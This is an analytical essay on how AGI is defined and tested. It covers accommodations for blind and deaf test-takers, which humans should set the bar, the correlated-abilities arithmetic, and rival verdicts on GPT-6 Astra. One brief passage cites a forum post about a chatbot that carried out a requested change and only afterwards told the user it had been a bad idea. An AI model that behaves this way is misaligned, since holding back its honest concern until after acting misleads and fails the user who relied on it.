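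### Removing an obstacle without changing the test

Suppose a blind law student has to take a printed exam in contract law. She scores 0, although she knows enough to score 70. Her result reflects how the university presented the questions and reveals nothing about her knowledge of contracts. Psychologists use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. A simple model of her score is

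$$x = \theta - d + \varepsilon$$

where

- $\theta$ is the score that her knowledge of the law deserves;
- $d$ is the number of points she loses to an obstacle, in this case 70;
- $\varepsilon$ is random error, such as a lucky guess.

An *accommodation* reduces $d$ without changing $\theta$. For example, the university could give her the exam in braille or let her use software that reads the questions aloud. A *modification* changes $\theta$, for example by replacing the hard questions with easier ones. Either might raise her score, but an employer could compare it with other students' scores only if the change was an accommodation.

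Whether a change to a test is an accommodation or a modification depends on what the test is meant to measure. Reading a passage aloud is an accommodation in a history exam, but a modification in a test of whether a child can read print. Extra time may be an accommodation for an essay, but it defeats the purpose of a test of speed. Letting a blind person feel a shape is an accommodation in a test of spatial reasoning, but a modification in a test of vision.

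One way to check a supposed accommodation is to see who benefits from it. If an extra half hour raises dyslexic students' scores by 12 points and other students' scores by 1, the time limit was probably an obstacle mainly for the dyslexic students. If everyone gains 12 points, the original exam was partly testing how fast students work, and giving only some of them extra time would be unfair.

Psychologists who test the intelligence of blind adults usually rely on spoken tasks, such as defining words or repeating numbers. For deaf people, they often use puzzles that involve little language and give the instructions in sign language. In the 1960s psychologists also developed tactile tests for blind people, including a version of Raven's matrices with raised patterns and tests that involve arranging blocks.

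These versions aren't perfectly equivalent to the originals. A sighted person can take in a whole matrix at a glance, while a blind person has to explore it piece by piece and remember the parts. Translating a test into sign language can also change its difficulty. Deaf signers typically repeat about five signed items in the right order, compared with about seven spoken items for hearing people, but the two groups do about equally well on some other memory tests. A psychologist who assumed the signed and spoken tests were equivalent would underestimate deaf people's memories.

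In one test, Hendrycks and colleagues present Raven's matrices both as pictures and as verbal descriptions, with two points for each version, because they "do not privilege any modality". Graders can treat modalities equally by requiring success in both or by accepting success in either one.

Hendrycks and colleagues require solving both visual and verbal versions of the puzzles, so a blind adult who solves every puzzle from its description gets only half marks for induction. Accepting either version is fairer if the aim is to measure whether someone can find the rule behind a pattern. It would also raise the scores of many current models, which do better when they receive the puzzles in words.

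A question about spatial navigation has a similar problem. The test-taker watches a video of a kitchen and has to say whether the stove is to the left of, to the right of or behind someone standing at the refrigerator and facing the window. Blind people solve problems like this in their own kitchens every day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ability as a sense of location in an environment, so the video prevents a blind person from showing an ability she may have. A grader could fix this by letting her walk around a real kitchen before she answers.

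### What people can know without seeing or hearing

Accommodations make sense only if the person has the ability in question. Blind and deaf people clearly can reason and use language. Researchers have also studied abilities that seem much more closely tied to sight.

*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites a 1985 study by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, which found that blind children learn to use "look", "see" and the names of colours appropriately from an early age. They also learn grammar on the same schedule as sighted children. One blind girl in the study raised her hands when an adult told her to look up, because she sensibly took "look" to mean exploring something with her hands.

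The 2026 paper offers one possible explanation for these findings, a model of the mind in which a central hub combines information from whichever senses are available. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Campbell and colleagues, which found that the language blind children hear doesn't differ systematically from what sighted children hear, so blind children evidently don't need special speech to learn a language.

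Using colour words correctly doesn't require much understanding of colour, because a child could memorise that grass is green. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested whether blind adults knew more than that. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. For example, both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars. The blind participants understood why some things have a typical colour and others don't.

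Blind people can also imagine objects turning in space. In 1976 Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback asked people to feel two shapes and decide whether they were identical or mirror images. The further one shape was turned from the other, the longer people took to answer, including people who had been blind from an early age. Sighted people show the same pattern with pictures, which suggests that both groups rotate the shape in their minds. The participants who had lost their sight early were slower and made more mistakes than blindfolded sighted people, so vision seems to help people develop this ability, though they can develop it without sight.

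Research on deaf children supports Turing's point about communication. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language at about the same ages as hearing children learn to speak. Those without a language they can perceive in their early years often have lasting difficulties. They need someone to communicate with, and sign language works as well as speech for this.

### Can the sensory requirements be defended?

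Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a kind of AI, so their definition doesn't apply to people, and they aren't claiming that blind people lack general intelligence. But a program that reproduced Keller's mind exactly and communicated by text would score at most 74, even though it could study for a degree, write an autobiography and remember its friends. If this program isn't an AGI, then general intelligence must mean something different in machines than in people.

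That consequence could be acceptable given the paper's focus on abilities "frequently possessed by well-educated individuals", which include sight. But this focus is narrower than general intelligence, because a mind can be general without having all the usual human abilities.

Keller's case is no objection if a score of 100 is sufficient for AGI but not necessary, but then the points a machine loses for poor sight don't count against it either. Hendrycks and colleagues can still argue that GPT-5 isn't an AGI because it can't store new memories, but that argument would be just as strong if nobody had tested GPT-5's vision.

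Another defence is that visual tests also measure spatial reasoning, which people use to pack a suitcase or understand a diagram. This is a good reason to keep some of them, but it applies to only about 4 of the 14 points that a blind adult loses: 2 for visual reasoning, 1 for spatial scanning (such as finding a path through a maze) and 1 for spatial navigation. With suitable tactile tests, the blind adult's maximum could rise from 86 to 90. The other 10 points are mostly for understanding, remembering and producing pictures and videos.

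Some of those points would be difficult for sighted people too. A system gets one point for producing simple videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which hardly anyone could do without a camera or special software. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that generating images isn't directly comparable to a human ability, but they include it because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images a critical part of general intelligence "in the modern era". This would imply that people who can't make pictures lack a critical part of general intelligence, which is false of Keller.

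Finally, a system that can't see is less useful. It can't check an X-ray or notice that a child has climbed onto the roof. Hendrycks and colleagues add that poor visual reasoning limits what AI agents can do on a computer. Employers have good reason to care about these limits, and a definition based on economic value, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, can reasonably take them into account.

Usefulness is different from intelligence, though. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not economically valuable AI. If usefulness were the reason for including sight, they should also include touch, since a robot that could feel would be much better at cooking or nursing. Some of the disadvantage also comes from how people design things. Blind people use computers with software that reads the screen aloud, which works much better on some websites than on others.

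### When text gives machines an advantage

If researchers stopped requiring sight and hearing, they might be tempted to test only in text. That would make testing easier, but language models have had more training in text than in any other modality.

Burnell and colleagues treat text as a separate modality for machines. People read with their eyes, or with their fingers if they read braille. Language models receive text as *tokens*, chunks that software has already separated, so they don't have to find the letters in an image. Burnell and colleagues call this an "easier" version of reading and propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

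Tokens can also make a task harder. Hendrycks and colleagues include spelling questions, such as how many times "t" appears in "tennessee". A model may receive a whole word as one or two tokens, so it has to rely on the spelling it has learned instead of looking at the letters, like a person who hears the word and has to count the letters in her head. GPT-4 got no points for this part of the test, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to its difficulty with tokens. If the purpose is to test whether a system can spell, separating the letters with spaces would be a fair accommodation.

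Text can be an accommodation in visual tests too. The ARC Prize Foundation has given models its coloured grids as rows of digits, because the aim is to test whether they can find a rule. A blind person could do the same puzzles on a board with raised shapes. Neither version is exactly equivalent to the original. For example, symmetry that is obvious in a picture is much harder to notice in a list of digits.

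The more serious problem is that the same written answer can be better evidence about a person than about a model. Suppose both say that a glass bottle will probably break if it falls on concrete. A blind woman has handled glass, heard it shatter and learned to keep her bare feet away from the pieces. The model may have read the answer thousands of times. GPT-5 got full marks for common sense in text. The best models had trouble with physically impossible events in videos, which a test limited to familiar written questions would have missed, although poor vision may explain some of that trouble.

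Based on existing scores, dropping the sensory tests would raise GPT-4's score from 27% to 36% and GPT-5's from 57% to 62%. These tests cover visual and auditory processing and working memory, and account for 26 of the 100 points. Keller could in principle have earned the other 74 if graders had adapted the remaining tests for her. GPT-4 earned 27 of those 74 points and GPT-5 earned 46.

That is a fairly small improvement, because written tests can also expose GPT-5's lack of lasting memory and its hallucinations. A test that covered only mathematics and literacy would raise its score much more, to 100%. Researchers can let a system take tests in text without inflating its score that much, as long as they keep testing the abilities in which models are weak.

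## Which humans should set the bar?

Even if a test is adapted so that Keller could take it, someone still has to decide how well she, or a machine, must do. An amateur who can get through a Mozart sonata plays the piano better than nearly all adults and worse than every concert pianist, so "human level" at the piano could mean very different levels of skill. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, find the same ambiguity in the definition that Legg and Goertzel popularised, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, because it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

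Definitions of AGI set at least five different bars. One of the most demanding comes from a survey of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Bar | Who uses it | What the machine must match |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Legg and Goertzel | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | That adult's range of abilities and skill at them |
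| A skilled professional | Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th percentile of workers in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| The best human in each field | Morris and colleagues, for their top level | Better than every human at a wide range of tasks |
| All humans together | OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work |

Each bar sets a breadth of abilities and a depth of skill, and the two needn't be based on the same person. Hendrycks and colleagues want both to be within reach of one educated adult, "not a superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know and can do. OpenAI's Charter bases its breadth on the whole workforce. It doesn't require a machine to beat the best surgeon or the best accountant, but it does require more breadth than any one person has, since nobody can do most jobs as well as the people who already do them.

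How far the Charter's bar exceeds what one person can do depends on whether one counts workers or occupations. A quick learner could probably pick up cashier, clerical and assembly-line work in a few weeks each, and so many people hold those jobs that she might be able to learn the jobs of half of all workers. But learning half of all occupations, from anaesthetist to patent lawyer, would take her several lifetimes.

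### From unskilled to superhuman

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the single bar with a scale. They grade systems on *performance*, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality*, or how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard. A system is either narrow, handling a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

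| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that followed instructions about toy blocks | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
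| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so ChatGPT was only "Emerging" in 2023, even though it already wrote short essays at the "Competent" level. Autonomy has a separate scale because a company can build a very capable system and still leave the decisions to people.

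The scale helps sort older definitions. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits Legg's wording best and that OpenAI's Charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". They don't explain why the Charter, which only says "outperform humans", should mean the top 1%.

"Competent" is also harder to reach than it sounds, because the percentiles above Level 1 are based only on adults who have the skill. If one adult in ten can read music, the median music reader is in the top 5% of all adults. A machine that matched the median skilled adult in translation, tax law and radiology would have a range of skills that no human has. If the list of tasks contained only things that nearly everyone learns, such as reading and planning a trip, a machine at the same level would be close to a typical adult. Morris and colleagues leave the list open, so "Competent AGI" could describe either machine.

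Somebody also has to decide who counts as skilled. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 600 know the rules of chess and 50 play in a club. The median player who knows the rules ranks about 300th, the median club player ranks about 25th, and a machine could easily fall between them. Morris and colleagues make a similar slip when they rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw. That doesn't show that it draws better than 90% of illustrators.

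*Levels of AGI* doesn't specify what share of tasks a system must pass, but suggests it would be very high, though below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. That is stricter than its definition of the levels, which requires only "most" tasks, so 51% would be enough. Its table has only two settings for generality, narrow and general, so a system that could do half of all office work has no obvious place in it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also grades generality in levels.

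Finally, the bar depends on whether the human professional works with software, including AI. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing whichever comparison is more informative, which for a self-driving car means a driver with modern safety aids. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to buy the car, but a bar that includes AI tools rises whenever the tools improve.

### Better than nine professionals in ten, at everything

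The Forecasting Research Institute avoids that problem by comparing machines with human performance in 2025. Under its definition, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

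This is far more than any person could do. It is also hard for a machine, because the word "every" means that falling short in one occupation disqualifies it. A system that outperformed the best lawyers and programmers but was only as good as an 85th-percentile therapist wouldn't count. A system that a company kept to itself wouldn't count either, whereas Morris and colleagues would accept a laboratory demonstration.

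The institute put this definition to its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

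The 2050 date assumes that it happens this century, and there is a one-in-five chance that it doesn't. Including that chance, the experts' forecasts reach even odds when the chance conditional on it happening this century is 62.5%, some time between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly. Two months later, Metaculus forecasters put Barnett's "first general AI system" in 2032. The difference in the bar probably explains a good part of that gap, but the forecasters were also different people.

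A footnote in the institute's article gives another bar, a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, 10,000 are at or above the 90th percentile and only one is the best. Anyone quoting the 2050 date should therefore include the definition.

### Should most people pass?

People who argue about AGI online disagree about whether a definition is flawed if most humans would fail it. Some think it is, because humans are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them must be describing something else. They think the mistake is easy to make, because "anything a human can do on a computer" sounds like an ordinary standard but includes the work of Fields Medal winners. Sceptics can then say that human-level AI is a long way off because machines can't yet do things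 that very few people can do.

This side also worries that a very high bar makes people complacent. If people keep answering "it's not AGI" until a machine outdoes the best expert in every field, they will have no name for the dangerous stages before that. And a machine that good already has a name, superintelligence. Chen, lead author on a 2026 article in *Nature*, takes a similar view. Johnson, writing for the University of California, quotes him as saying that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence". Chen doesn't require a machine to know everything or solve every problem, because no individual can.

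Their opponents object to a definition that most humans meet. They say human intelligence is important because it produces vaccines, rockets and new mathematics, all of which come from people doing things that most people can't. The public has also read for years that AGI might transform the world or destroy it. If a company announces AGI and means a machine that reasons like an average adult, readers will reasonably think it means a machine that could do those things. The first side answers that those warnings were really about superintelligence, and that it is better to clarify a confusing term than to leave it as it is.

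The two sides want the term for different purposes. One wants to classify minds, and the other wants a warning that the world is about to change. Two people could therefore agree about what every machine will be able to do in every year until 2060 and still give dates for AGI that are twenty years apart. Most of the arguments fail because they judge a definition by a purpose it wasn't meant to serve. A test meant to warn of major change can work well even if ordinary people would fail it. Ordinary people seldom change history, but that isn't a reason to reject a classification of minds that sets the bar at their level.

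A harder problem for those who want an alarm is that the skill of one machine is a poor guide to its effects. One average clerk does not transform an economy, but a company that could run ten million machines of the same skill day and night, for a few pence an hour each, might. A brilliant machine might be too expensive to use, which is presumably why the Forecasting Research Institute caps the cost. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* adds that a technology changes a whole society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. An alarm that measured cost and spread directly would be more useful than one based on a percentile.

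Ordinary people are bad at many things only because nobody has taught them, which is a problem for those who want a classification. Plenty of adults don't know how to play chess, but a machine that couldn't learn to play a decent game would seem to lack something they have. One proposal is to compare the machine with the median person after both have had the same month of training. The training could also cover things no newcomer could know, such as a firm's confidential procedures, so that neither is at an unfair disadvantage. This proposal shares Chollet's emphasis on learning and sets the bar at a level ordinary people can reach.

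A bar that most people pass can still be hard for machines. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chatbot that made a requested change and then, when asked, said the change hadn't been a good idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. Most twelve-year-olds would have objected before making the change. One anecdote proves little, but it shows how a machine could do well on exams and still fall short of an ordinary person.

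### Few people are above average at everything

A bar set at the median sounds as if half the population would clear it. That is true of one ability, but Burnell and colleagues compare machines with people on ten. If the ten abilities were unrelated, being above the median on all of them would be like tossing ten heads in a row, and

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

so about one person in a thousand would qualify.

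Mental abilities are related, though, as Spearman noticed. Suppose that scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. The answer is then 1 in 11, and there is a way to see this without any difficult mathematics:

1. For each person, draw eleven random numbers from the same bell curve. Ten of them belong to one ability each, and the eleventh is shared.
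2. Let the score on each ability be its own number minus the shared number. Half the variation in every score then comes from the shared number, so any two scores correlate at 0.5, as required.
3. These scores have a median of zero. A person is therefore above the median on an ability whenever its own number is larger than the shared number.
4. To be above the median on all ten, the shared number has to be the smallest of the eleven.
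5. All eleven come from the same curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that it is the shared one is 1/11, or about 9%.

The value of 0.5 is a plausible assumption. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation, according to the figures Krakauer uses. If ten tests all correlate equally at $r$, that share is $(1 + 9r)/10$, so 40% corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 and 60% to 0.56. The table gives the result for each.

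| Correlation between every pair | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.33 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.56 | 1 in 9 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

Nobody has yet tested a large sample of people in all ten faculties on DeepMind's list, so the real correlations may differ. They would have to be close to perfect for half of all adults to qualify.

This changes how to read the three imaginary profiles in the DeepMind paper. The first system falls below the human median on at least one faculty, and Burnell and colleagues say that it has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, ten adults in eleven would also fall below the median on at least one. Most of them manage well enough, partly because they choose work that suits them.

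How far the system falls below the median matters much more. Under the same assumptions, half of all people have at least one ability below about the 14th percentile. A machine whose weakest ability is at the 14th percentile is therefore no weaker there than a typical person is in their own weakest ability, but very few people have any ability as low as the 0.1st percentile.

The second system is above the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the sample. That is correct for any one faculty, but the half that scores below the system differs from one faculty to the next. If the system only just exceeds every median, one person in eleven is worse than it on every faculty, one is better on every faculty, and the other nine are better on some and worse on others. The system would have to reach about the 86th percentile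 on every faculty for half of the sample to be no better than it on any of them.

The third system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say it can match almost anyone in the sample across the board. This description is accurate, because at most 1% of people beat the system on each faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one, however the scores are correlated. They considered requiring a system to beat the highest human score instead, but found it hard to say how uncertain that score would be. That score also depends on how many people take the test, since the best of 10,000 people will usually beat the best of 100. This is a practical objection to any definition that uses the best human.

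### Are humans general at all?

All these bars assume that some human, or humanity as a whole, is a good standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) disagree in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy and chess feels hard, but programmers found chess much easier to automate. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, loses to ordinary software. They say he is good at chess only by human standards. Bats navigate by echo, which people do badly if at all.

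Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition based on humans contradicts itself by using the word "general". They apply this criticism to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. They also reject definitions that really are general, such as Legg and Hutter's, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment.

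Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, had already made this argument in public, and Demis Hassabis responded in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but he called brains "extremely general" because in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

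Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time and memory, so even if the brain could in principle compute anything, in practice it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good answer to Hassabis's argument from computability. His argument also has a separate flaw, which is that it applies equally to a cheap laptop with unlimited memory. The laptop could compute anything computable too, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent.

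Their own argument also proves too much. If "general" means able to handle a large share of all possible problems, nothing is or ever will be general, and the word is useless. People normally use it as a comparison. A general practitioner can't operate on a brain, but her work is general next to a heart surgeon's. *General intelligence*, a LessWrong article, uses the term this way, to describe the extraordinary variety of things that people, compared with other animals, achieve in fields for which they have no instincts. For example, people aren't born knowing algebra or how to sail, but they can learn both, and chimpanzees don't.

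On this view, Carlsen is evidence for human generality. He learned chess without an evolved instinct for it, and with the same brain he could have studied law or learned Portuguese, which a chess program can't do. His losses to software show how limited human skill is in chess, but not how many different things a person can learn.

The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a machine must resemble a human to be general. *General intelligence* points out that breadth and human levels of performance go together in people but may not in other kinds of mind. A machine might learn hundreds of new skills quickly yet remain worse than a child at recognising faces.

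Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This emphasis on learning is close to Chollet's, and it doesn't penalise a machine for lacking skills it hasn't yet needed. But their definition still sets the bar by humans, and by the best of them, since exceeding humans at chess means beating Carlsen. It also covers "any" human task, although they criticise OpenAI's Charter because testers would face an ever-growing list of tasks. They leave others to decide what makes a task useful.

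## What do the rival definitions say about GPT-6 Astra, and who decides?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI, without giving them a definition. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

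Brockman had been more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about people's opinions, and it could come true even if everyone had a different threshold in mind. AGI Society attributes a firmer statement to the interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but the transcript doesn't contain it. The statement matches what Axios heard at the briefing.

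On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang first said OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then deleted that post and gave the number as 100,000. He also promised 400,000 more. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). TechSpot (2026) says Huang sounds as if he is trying to sell chips, and notes that he had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

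Not everyone who agrees with him has a financial interest in selling chips. In March, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor reported that the physicist who invented the term, evidently Gubrud, also thought AGI was already here.

### One system, many verdicts

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, which the AGI Society published on 10 September, compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The table below starts from that comparison and adds several other definitions. "Untested" means that nobody seems to have published the trial or comparison the definition calls for. "Undecidable" means that no trial of Astra could settle the matter because of how the test is worded or designed.

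| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five minutes or two hours | GPT-4.5 passed the short version in 2025 | Untested |
| Lovelace Test | Depends on how full an explanation the designers must give | Undecidable |
| Wozniak's coffee test | No trial with a robot | Untested |
| Goertzel's university degree | No enrolment | Untested |
| Nilsson's employment test | Gives a share of jobs but no pass mark | Undecidable |
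| Metaculus's two lists | Both questions still open in autumn 2026 | Untested |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No published grading | Untested |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Astra has already read about relativity | Undecidable |
| A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, 62.7% without | Met with one harness, not met with the other |
| 100% on ten human abilities | No published score; GPT-5 got 57% | Untested |
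| OpenAI's Charter | Scores on work-like tasks, without a full comparison with people | Untested |
| Better than nine professionals in ten, in every non-physical occupation | No comparison across occupations | Untested |
| Expert-level performance, as Chen and colleagues describe it | They judged that earlier models had reached it | Met, in their judgement |
| Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers | Not met |

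Most of the verdicts are "untested", so a large part of the argument about Astra concerns missing evidence. Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A Turing test like Jones and Bergen's needs only a few hundred people, and graders could test Astra on the ten abilities without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

AGI Society is more generous on the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, listing "prior GPT evidence" for both. But it warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. By the same reasoning, Astra shouldn't get credit for GPT-4.5's conversations. Astra would probably do at least as well, but that is a guess.

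Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it creates something that its designers can't account for by pointing to its design. This was a demanding test when programmers wrote every rule themselves. Nobody can trace how a large language model arrives at a particular limerick, so nearly everything it writes would pass if the designers had to give that kind of account. The model would fail if they only had to say that they trained it on many limericks.

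Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester, a consultancy, thinks Astra meets the definition it had published thirteen months earlier. It accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI, because he had helped develop the ten-ability definition but now pointed to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

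That complaint is fair about the Nobel-worthy discovery, but Marcus didn't need to change definitions to disagree with Huang. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, and nobody has shown that Astra comes close. Its score would also depend on the grader. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from the user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the scratchpad a workaround, so two graders who agreed about everything Astra did could still differ by up to ten points.

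### Does Astra outperform people at most paid work?

Under OpenAI's Charter, an AGI must be highly autonomous and do most paid work better than people. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the company's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

OpenAI's launch page credits Astra with unmatched speed, precision and judgement on the most demanding professional work, and Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, calls it "state-of-the-art" in that area. But "state-of-the-art" means better than other models, and the Charter requires a comparison with people.

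The published scores don't include a human baseline. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line. It also reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A score of 41.4% would put Astra ahead of experienced office workers if they would get 35% on the same tasks, but far behind them if they would get 90%.

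A human baseline would still leave out physical work, which a model that runs only on computers can't do. Suppose nursing, building, cooking and the like make up 30% of the value of all work. To outperform people at more than half of the total, Astra would have to beat them at more than

$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.3} \approx 71\%$$

of everything else. If physical work made up half the total, no purely digital system could meet the Charter's wording, however clever it was.

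Astra's autonomy is hard to judge from its launch. In OpenAI's video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Axios cautions that it is not yet clear whether Astra can do such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". One such failure would mean that Astra doesn't meet Hassabis's definition, which requires all the cognitive abilities humans have. Under Chollet's definition, it would show that people can still find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. It would hardly matter under the Charter, because few employers pay for tasks an eight-year-old can do.

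### The case that AGI arrived before Astra

Some researchers think AGI arrived earlier than Brockman and Huang said. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that the leading language models were already general, because they could handle many topics and tasks, including ones their developers hadn't planned for. They expected people to look back on those models much as they look back on ENIAC, which was completed in 1945 and is remembered as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was flawed and soon surpassed. Goertzel disagreed, arguing the same year that gradually improving language models was not a practical route to human-level AGI, though such models might form part of one.

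Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a fuller case in *Nature* on 2 February 2026, seven months before Astra. They informally define general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that there is no "bright line" test for it and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. People can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

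Chen and his co-authors judge machines by the standard of evidence that people apply to each other, and they see no reason to ask for more. People infer that a colleague understands her job from how she talks, behaves and solves problems, without looking inside her head, and they become more confident as the evidence accumulates.

Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which they call superhuman because so few people make one. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more evidence than anyone demands of another person.

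The second tier requires feats that hardly any humans achieve, such as winning an olympiad medal. But as Johnson describes them, neither of the first two tiers requires remembering what was learned a few days earlier, which nearly all humans can do. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Whether machines had general intelligence in February 2026 depends a good deal on whether that weakness is central or peripheral.

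### Objections and replies

Critics often say that a language model can't be generally intelligent because it has no body. Chen and his co-authors answer that people would readily call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Critics also object that models don't set their own goals. Chen and his co-authors reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. They accept that models hallucinate but point out that people confidently report false memories too.

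They also consider the objection that children learn a concept from a few examples while models need vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. On Chollet's view, the faster learner is still the more intelligent of the two. Critics also doubt that a model can keep learning once it is finished, as the slower master did.

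Daniel Story, one of several philosophers who replied in the comments on Daily Nous, pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismisses the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio lacks an ability that the definition requires. Chen and his co-authors could say that the word "almost" allows for this, or that movement isn't cognitive, but then they need a principle for deciding which abilities a machine may lack.

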